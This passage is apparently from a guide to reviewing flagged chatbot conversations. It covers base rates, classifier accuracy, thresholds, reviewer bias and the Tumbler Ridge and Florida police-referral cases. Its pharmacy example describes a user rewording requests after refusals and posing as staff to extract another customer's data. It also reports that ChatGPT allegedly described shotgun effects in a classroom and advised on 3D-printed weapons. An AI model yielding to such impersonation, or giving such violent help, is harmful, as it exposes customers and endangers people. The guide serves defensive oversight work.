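The pharmacy might do better to estimate a base rate for a narrower group, such as conversations in which somebody asks about another customer's order. Perhaps 2,000 of the million conversations fit this description and 100 of those are malicious, a base rate of 5% instead of 0.1%. But a flag will probably be weaker evidence of malice within this group, because such requests are one of the things that trigger it. If the screen flags 90% of the group's malicious conversations and half of its innocent ones, then 90 of its 1,040 flags are correct, or about 9%. Applying the screen's general ratio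 of 18 to the 5% base rate would have given 49%.

### How often people confirm a flag

Moore's study also provides a rare measurement of how often a language model's flags on real chatbot conversations are correct. The model, a version of Google's Gemini 3, read each message with the three before it and scored the message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a description. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most of the study's 28 descriptions, but the researchers raised it to 9 for those concerning harm so that more of the matches would be correct.

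Two researchers then read every message that the model had marked as expressing violent or suicidal thoughts, and settled their disagreements by discussion:

| The model's mark | Messages marked | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent thoughts about others | 133 | 82 | 61.7% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 81 | 69 | 85.2% |

With so few messages, the true share could plausibly range from 53% to 70% for violent thoughts and from 76% to 91% for suicidal ones. These ranges should be somewhat wider, because one person may have written many of the messages. The researchers also knew that the model had marked every message they read, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

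Nearly four in ten of the violence flags were wrong, even though the model wrongly flagged only 51 messages. If users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages, its false positive rate was roughly 0.03%, far below the 5% in the invented example. The share of wrong flags was still high because so few messages were violent.

The share of flags confirmed would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the participants' logs were unusual. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that they had to kill its employees. If violent and suicidal messages were ten times rarer among ordinary users and the model's error rates stayed the same, the model would correctly flag about 8 violent messages in a collection of the same size and wrongly flag about 51 others. Only 14% of its flags for violence would then be right. For suicidal thoughts, the share would fall from 85% to about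 37%.

The error rates might be different in ordinary traffic. People who want a recipe or a spreadsheet formula seldom write anything that looks violent, which would reduce false flags. But ordinary traffic also includes crime novelists, gamers and people upset by the news, and the researchers had refined the model's instructions on the participants' logs, not on logs from users like these. An operator would have to repeat the check on its own flags.

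The confirmations also show only that a message expressed a violent thought, and many people who express one will never act on it. The relevant base rate is that of whatever the operator intends to act on. If one in ten of the 82 confirmed messages came from somebody with a real plan (an invented figure), only about 6% of the model's 133 flags would have pointed to a plan.

A high share of correct flags also doesn't show how many cases the model missed. Raising the cutoff from 7 to 9 removes uncertain cases, including some in which people described a violent thought indirectly. Moore and colleagues give the example of euphemisms for suicide, which an automated tool may not recognize.

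### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but as Rijo points out, it published almost nothing that would help an outsider judge the number. It gave no total for users or conversations, no count of arrests or charges, and no figures from an earlier quarter for comparison.

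The missing figures are the number of users, which would show how rare referrals are; the number of referrals that police found credible, which would show how often OpenAI was right; and the number of dangerous users OpenAI didn't refer. The 200 referrals could include 180 real plots or 20. The total could rise because violence became more common, because detection improved, or because OpenAI lowered its threshold.

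OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. In the announcement, it promises "relevant data" but, as Rijo notes, doesn't commit to particular measures, such as referrals by country.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organization that reviews reports of child abuse material and child endangerment and passes them to the police. That is hundreds of times the count for planned violence, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more common child abuse is on ChatGPT, because the two counts have different units and different thresholds for reporting. OpenAI explains in an earlier report on child safety that it may send NCMEC several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that the total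 includes follow-up reports.

Counts also depend on what a company looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI therefore didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were, and a low count from that period would not have meant they were rare.

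### When reviewers can't read everything

The hypothetical screen would flag 50,850 conversations for the pharmacy to review. The student raters in the AIMS study took a median of 57 seconds to describe and rate a single prompt. At that speed, reviewing every flagged conversation once would take about 800 hours, and whole conversations take longer to read than single prompts.

Real review teams face the same problem on a larger scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

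A backlog lowers sensitivity just as a bad classifier does. If the pharmacy has time to read only 5,600 of its flagged conversations and picks them at random, it will read about 99 of the 900 malicious ones. This reduces sensitivity from 90% to about 10%, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

The pharmacy would do better with a stricter screen. Suppose raising the threshold lowers the sensitivity to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. The screen would then flag 5,595 conversations, 600 of them malicious. For the same amount of reading, the reviewers would see six times as many attacks, and nearly 11% of the flags would be right. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first has the same effect. Even so, 400 malicious conversations would never reach a reviewer, so the operator should still read a few low-scoring conversations at random to find out what the screen is missing.

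### Setting a threshold from costs

How sure a reviewer needs to be depends on what will happen to the user. Suppose that p is the probability that the user is malicious. Acting is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it can be expected to do to an innocent person:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm to an innocent user

Rearranging gives the threshold:

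p > harm to an innocent user / (harm to an innocent user + harm prevented)

For the pharmacy, we assume that stopping an impostor prevents 40 units of harm, where one unit is the annoyance of having to prove who you are. The other harm figures below are also invented. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to reach the threshold from a base rate of 0.1%.

| Action | Harm to an innocent user | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
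|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for proof of identity | 1 | 2.4% | 25 |
| Suspend the account | 20 | 33% | 500 |
| Report the user to the police | 400 | 91% | 9,990 |

A flag from the invented screen has a ratio of 18, which is slightly too low to justify even asking for proof of identity. A flag and an independent review together have a ratio of 72, which is high enough to justify asking for proof of identity but far too low to justify suspending anyone.

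The same costs can be used to choose the screen's own threshold. Suppose every flag automatically leads to a request for proof of identity, which always stops an impostor. The total cost is then 40 for each missed attack and 1 for each innocent customer inconvenienced:

no screen: 1,000 × 40 = 40,000

original screen: 100 × 40 + 49,950 = 53,950

stricter screen: 400 × 40 + 4,995 = 20,995

The original screen catches 90% of attacks but is still worse than no screen. But if each attack did 200 units of harm instead of 40, it would result in the least total harm of the three options, at 69,950 units.

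This method works less well for threats of violence. If missing a planned murder is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly reporting someone, the threshold for reporting is a probability of 1 in 1,001. If one conversation in a thousand comes from a would-be killer, that threshold would justify reporting every user to the police. This result is clearly wrong, probably because it depends on the assumption that every false report does the same harm. Police who receive a million reports can't act on the real ones, so each false report does more harm as the number grows. A referral also prevents harm only if the police can find the person in time and have grounds to act. If that happens in one case in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%.

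The harm of a false report is also easy to underestimate. Futurism raises the possibility of someone posing as another person and typing violent threats into ChatGPT so that police raid the victim's home. Anyone who learns what triggers a referral can try this, and a lower threshold makes it easier.

OpenAI sets different thresholds for different actions. It says that it may notify a teenager's parents of "possible signs of acute distress", that it bans users who break its rules on violence, and that it goes to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal against a ban, so a mistaken ban does less harm than a mistaken police visit. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) notes that chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, so they largely choose their own threshold for calling the police.

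In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in Canada after its systems detected possible misuse for violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, but the company decided that the activity, though enough for a ban, didn't meet its threshold for a referral. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police later accused the same person of killing eight people. The case shows how terrible the consequences of a miss can be. To decide whether the threshold was too high, one would also need to know how many other users had written similar things and hurt nobody, because with a lower threshold OpenAI would have referred them to the police as well.

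OpenAI has since promised the Canadian government that it will periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. Any operator has reason to do the same, because base rates change. If an influx of impostors raised the pharmacy's malicious share from 0.1% to 5%, the original screen's flags would be right 49% of the time, and by the costs in the table, a single flag would justify suspending an account. If the pharmacy kept suspending accounts on a single flag after the share fell back to 0.1%, about 98% of the accounts it suspended would belong to innocent customers.

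## Working through a case and wording the finding

The costs of an action show how sure a reviewer needs to be before taking it. The reviewer still has to work out how sure the evidence allows them to be, and to report that in words a colleague won't misread. A sensible order of work is:

1. Record what the user and the chatbot wrote and did, without explaining it.
2. Write down the rival explanations, and how likely each one is, before judging between them.
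3. Have a second reviewer judge the case without knowing the first reviewer's view or what happened afterwards.
4. Look for the outside record that would best separate the explanations still in play.
5. State the finding and how confident the reviewers are in it.
6. Log the result, so that the operator can measure error rates later.

### The pharmacy case in numbers

"The user made five attempts to trick the chatbot" is a judgment about intent, even though it looks like a description. In a neutral record, an investigator would write that the user asked for details of another customer's order, reworded the request four times after refusals, and then claimed to be a member of staff.

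The reviewer's three explanations are clumsy use, a script, and an impostor typing by hand. An impostor who runs a script counts under "script", because the explanations mustn't overlap. Suppose that among flagged conversations of this kind, 90% are clumsy use, 8% are scripts and 2% are impostors. Suppose also that a clumsy user rewords a request this persistently 10% of the time, a script 60% and an impostor 40%. Multiplying each starting share by the matching probability gives:

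clumsy use: 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.090

script: 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048

impostor: 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008

These add up to 0.146, and dividing each by that total gives about 62%, 33% and 5%. Clumsy use is still the most likely explanation, even though the other two explanations would produce this much rewording more often. A reviewer who hadn't written down the starting shares could easily have concluded that a script was responsible.

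The fourth step is to choose which record to look up. Here the server's log of message times would help more than the staff list, because the main question is whether the transcript shows clumsy use or a script, and the log separates those two far better. The staff list could test the user's claim to be staff, but it wouldn't help much. If one in three clumsy users who make that claim really are staff, then not finding the user on the list raises the odds of an impostor over clumsy use by a factor of only 1.5.

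Suppose the log shows that all six messages arrived within four seconds. The probability of that might be 0.001 for a clumsy user, 0.5 for a script and 0.01 for an impostor, who could be pasting in prepared text. The whole calculation then looks like this:

| | Clumsy use | Script | Impostor typing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Probability of the rewording | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
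| After the rewording | 62% | 33% | 5% |
| Probability of six messages in four seconds | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| After the log | 0.4% | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The numbers are invented, so it helps to check how much the answer depends on them. If clumsy users were ten times as likely to produce such a log, perhaps because of a fault in the pharmacy's app, the probability of a script would still be about 96%. If the messages had instead arrived over several minutes, the log would have been less decisive. The probability of clumsy use would have risen only to about 74%, because half the scripts in this example also send their messages slowly.

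The reviewer still doesn't know who ran the script or why. It could have been the pharmacy's engineers, a customer's AI assistant or an attacker, and the 99% figure isn't evidence for any one of them over the others. The next record to check is the engineers' list of test messages. If the six messages are on it, the reviewer can close the case. If they aren't, the reviewer can rule out a recorded test, but still can't tell whether the sender was an attacker or an assistant that was trying too hard.

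### What the second reviewer shouldn't know

Forensic scientists have studied how experts judge evidence after learning irrelevant facts about the case. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. The researchers didn't reveal this. They told the experts instead that the prints came from the case in which the FBI wrongly matched a man to the Madrid train bombing, and asked them to ignore this and judge the prints alone. Three experts now said the prints didn't match, one said there wasn't enough information, and one repeated the original verdict.

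The fingerprint study tested only five experts, the story they were told was a very strong hint, and no comparison group re-examined old prints without such a story. A later study, *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), removed the context instead. Dror and Hampikian took DNA evidence from a real rape case and gave it to 17 examiners who knew nothing about the case. The original examiners, who did know about the case, had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded. Of the 17 new examiners, twelve excluded the suspect, four called the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original conclusion. Some of the difference may come from ordinary disagreement, since the 17 also disagreed with one another.

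Neither study involved chat reviewers, but a transcript leaves at least as much room for interpretation as a fingerprint. The second reviewer should therefore see the transcript without the first reviewer's notes. If second reviewers receive only cases that a colleague found suspicious, they can still guess the verdict, so the operator should mix in some conversations that the first reviewer cleared. The second reviewer also needs relevant evidence such as message times and account records, preferably after writing down a first judgement of the text.

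The outcome is even harder to ignore because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on this bias, and mentions work on legal decisions, malpractice claims and accident investigations.

Telling people to disregard the outcome doesn't reliably work. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged how probable an outcome was under two sets of instructions, one to judge as if looking ahead and one to judge in hindsight. Two weeks later, everyone was told to judge it again as if looking ahead. Those whose previous judgement had also looked ahead gave the true outcome an average probability of 54%, compared with 63% for those whose previous judgement had been in hindsight.

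People also misremember what they used to think. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, about 400 people tried to recall how confident they had been before a task. Their memories had shifted towards how well they did (a modest effect, d = 0.36), and training didn't significantly reduce the shift.

However, learning the outcome doesn't always make it seem more foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points after people learned what had happened, and ratings of inevitability fell by 8.5. Their memory of what they had expected still moved 7.2 points towards the outcome. A written estimate is therefore valuable, because a reviewer who says "I always thought that account was dangerous" may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

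### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a Canadian user who had spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence, but it did not alert the police. According to The Decoder's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, some of the employees who debated the case saw signs of possible real violence and urged managers to contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

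OpenAI told the Canadian government that, based on what it could see in June 2025, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". It has a system meant to detect people who return after a ban, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after the police named her. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria to cover users who never mention a target, a method or a date, and says it would report the June account if it found it today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the authorities. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

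Survivors and victims' families give a different account in their lawsuits. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them (Bond, NPR, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the executive in charge of that team took part in the decision or that public relations played any role in it. British Columbia has also sued, and its complaint relies on the *Journal*'s reporting and on whistleblowers for the claim that safety staff recommended contacting the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

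Outsiders can't settle this by reading the June conversations, none of which were public as of April (Mother Jones, 2026). Alleged conversations have come out since, including one in which the chatbot vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers further allegations about the months before the shooting. Some of this material may come from after the ban, in which case the June reviewers couldn't have seen it. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over records of its dealings with the shooter, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

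The police had information that OpenAI apparently lacked. They had gone to the shooter's home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs, and at some point had confiscated guns there and later returned them, though she didn't use those guns in the attack. She also had a history of involuntary hospitalization. The best argument that a report would have helped is that an officer who received the June conversations could have read them alongside this history. But the police already knew a good deal and hadn't prevented the attack, and Mother Jones concludes that it is difficult to know whether a report would have prevented it.

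The threshold may have been too high, or the people applying it may have misjudged a case that met it. OpenAI's statement that it would report the account today suggests the first, and the plaintiffs allege something closer to the second. OpenAI could approximate the June decision without hindsight by mixing those conversations, with names removed, into a batch of others it flagged for violence that month. It could then ask reviewers who don't recognize the case which accounts they would report. The number of other accounts they chose would matter as much as whether they chose this one.

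### The Florida case

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup. Over about two months his messages turned into plans to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the messages to the local sheriff's office in May.

The log contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. A deputy who read it thought it showed rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts", according to a *Palm Beach Post* report quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. On its own, the deputy's view was one more interpretation of the text.

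But the sheriff's office could check it, because the woman had saved the harassing anonymous messages she received. According to Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026), detectives compared the messages with the log and found details that pointed to him. He had also told ChatGPT about a threat he said he had texted to her, which an outside record can confirm or contradict. A Chinese account of the case, APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), reports that deputies arrested him about six days after receiving the log.

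On August 13 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. His lawyer described a "difficult mental health episode" and said his client wasn't violent and didn't own any guns, although his client had told ChatGPT that he had bought specific weapons.

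The saved messages confirmed that he was threatening a real person and that the chats weren't fiction. They didn't show whether he would have carried out the plan, and he didn't plead guilty to attempting it. The report to the FBI was still clearly justified, because he was already stalking the woman and she was at risk whatever he did next.

### Why cases like these can't give an error rate

Both cases came to public attention because of how they turned out, so scoring them as one miss and one success would be misleading. Journalists rarely hear about an account that reviewers closed and whose owner then did nothing, or about a report that the police looked into and dropped.

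Suppose reviewers miss one person who goes on to kill. Their sensitivity was 0% if that person was the only future killer among the accounts they reviewed, but 99% if there were 100 and they reported the other 99. The news story about the miss would be the same in both cases, so we can't infer their sensitivity from it. We can't infer their false positive rate from it either.

More cases chosen in the same way wouldn't show how often human checks go wrong. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit over a user whose account OpenAI had deactivated for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The plaintiff says that a human safety team restored the account a day later, even though the chat logs named people he was targeting. He later faced charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If the allegations are true, a human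 check made things worse in this case. But we can't tell from the lawsuit how common such failures are, because people who got their accounts back after an obvious classifier mistake don't sue.

When the police act on a report and nobody gets hurt, it is also hard to tell whether the report prevented violence or none was coming. An operator can partly avoid this problem by measuring something it can check, such as whether the user had sent the threats they described.

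For every case, including those the reviewers closed, the log in step six should record the evidence they saw, their probabilities, the finding, the action, and anything the operator learned later. The operator can then investigate a random sample properly, using account records where it has them. It can also check whether the reviewers' probabilities are accurate, which a single case can't show. If reviewers put clumsy use at around 60% in 200 cases, about 120 of those should turn out to be clumsy use. If 180 do, the reviewers are too suspicious.

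### What more context adds

The accused gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest, what happens to school shooters in court, and how to take the safety off a shotgun. He asked the last question three minutes before he allegedly started firing. Mother Jones describes these chats based on a local television station's analysis. A student avoiding a lunch queue could have asked the first question, and a new gun owner could have asked the third. Someone who saw all three questions together, along with the suicidal thoughts in his earlier chats, would have had far more reason to worry.

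OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about worrying parts of earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time when there is a serious safety concern. In test scenarios where the danger emerged over several conversations, safe replies improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within a single long conversation, a wider set of updates improved safe replies by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm.

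OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. More importantly, the tests measured ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show that reviewers would judge intent more accurately with summaries. A chatbot can reply safely by being careful with everyone who might be at risk, without deciding who actually is, but a reviewer who suspends an account has to decide.

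The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety, but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A slightly wrong summary may make a chatbot a bit too cautious, whereas it may lead a reviewer to accuse somebody of writing something they didn't. Reviewers should therefore check the original messages.

Identity checks offer a different kind of context. OpenAI already asks for identification before allowing some sensitive computer-security work. The pharmacy could send a code to the phone number registered with an order and discuss the order only with someone who enters the code.

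Suppose that 60% of clumsy users could pass this check, because the others are carers without access to that phone, and that 2% of impostors could pass it with a stolen one. Leaving scripts aside, the probability that the user is an impostor is about 8% after the rewording. Passing the check lowers it to 0.3%, while failing raises it only to 18%. The pharmacy could therefore serve nearly anyone who passed with little worry, but treating failure as proof of an impostor would be wrong about four times in five.

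The check also lets the pharmacy protect its customers without working out what anyone intended. It can't detect someone who is entitled to the information but wants it for a bad reason, such as a controlling relative with access to the phone.

### Privacy and reporting

Each extra record helps the reviewer by revealing more about the user, but most of the users whose information is exposed this way are innocent. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that it might report threats to the police. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that the police often respond badly even to the reports they receive.

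Reporting may also change what people write. APPSO compares chatbots to therapists, whose patients speak openly partly because they expect confidentiality. A user who fears a police visit may stop mentioning violent thoughts, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can respond to them. If people with real plans are the first to keep quiet, the remaining flags will also become less accurate.

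Threat assessment professionals reply that attacks often follow a failure to share information, as when a teacher and a relative each know different things and nobody puts them together. Other users can report a threatening post on social media, but usually only the company can see a threat typed to a chatbot. Banning the account may just send the person to another chatbot. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's risk.

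Both sides have a point, and the best response depends on what a report leads to. Threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and police expertise, gather information from several sources before deciding whether to step in. Reporting an innocent user to such a team does less harm than sending armed officers to their home, so it can reasonably have a lower threshold. The team would also draw on outside records that chat reviewers lack. This only works where such teams exist and have time to investigate, and strangers would still be reading someone's private conversations.

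Companies also treat cases differently depending on the type of harm. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the privacy of those conversations. Mother Jones reports that AI companies also largely avoid looking at the conversations of corporate customers, who pay partly for that privacy, so a threat typed at work may never reach a reviewer.

### Wording the finding

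A finding should state what the reviewer observed, what they inferred from it and what they didn't check. The reviewer should avoid the phrase "consistent with an attack" unless the same sentence names the other explanations. The six pharmacy messages are consistent with an attack, but they could also have come from a carer, a nightly test or an AI assistant.

"We found no evidence of a plan" causes the opposite problem. The next reader may take it to mean that the user is harmless, even though the reviewer may have had no way to look for a plan.

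For the pharmacy case, once the reviewer has the log and has checked the engineers' list without finding a match, a full finding might read:

> The user asked for details of another customer's order, reworded the request four times after refusals, and then claimed to be staff. The chatbot disclosed nothing. All six messages arrived within four seconds, and we think a program very likely sent them (about 99%, based on our own estimates). The messages do not match any recorded test. We do not know who ran the program or why.

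Someone who reads this can decide to limit the rate of messages without accusing anybody. The table gives shorter examples for cases in which the reviewer has only the transcript:

| The transcript can support | The transcript can't support |
|---|---|
| "The user asked for another customer's order details and claimed to be staff after five refusals." | "The user tried to steal a customer's medical information." |
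| "The claim to be staff was probably an attempt to get round the refusal. The user's purpose is unclear." | "The user is an impostor." |
| "Clumsy use is the likeliest explanation (about 62%), followed by a script (33%)." | "The repeated attempts confirm an automated attack." |
| "Some of the wording resembles AI-written text. This may be a translation or a polished draft." | "A bot sent these messages." |
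| "Both conversations quote the same order number. They are too short for a useful comparison of style." | "The banned user has come back." |
| "The user described shooting people at a school and named no date. We could not check whether they have access to a gun." | "The user is planning an attack", or "The user is only fantasizing." |
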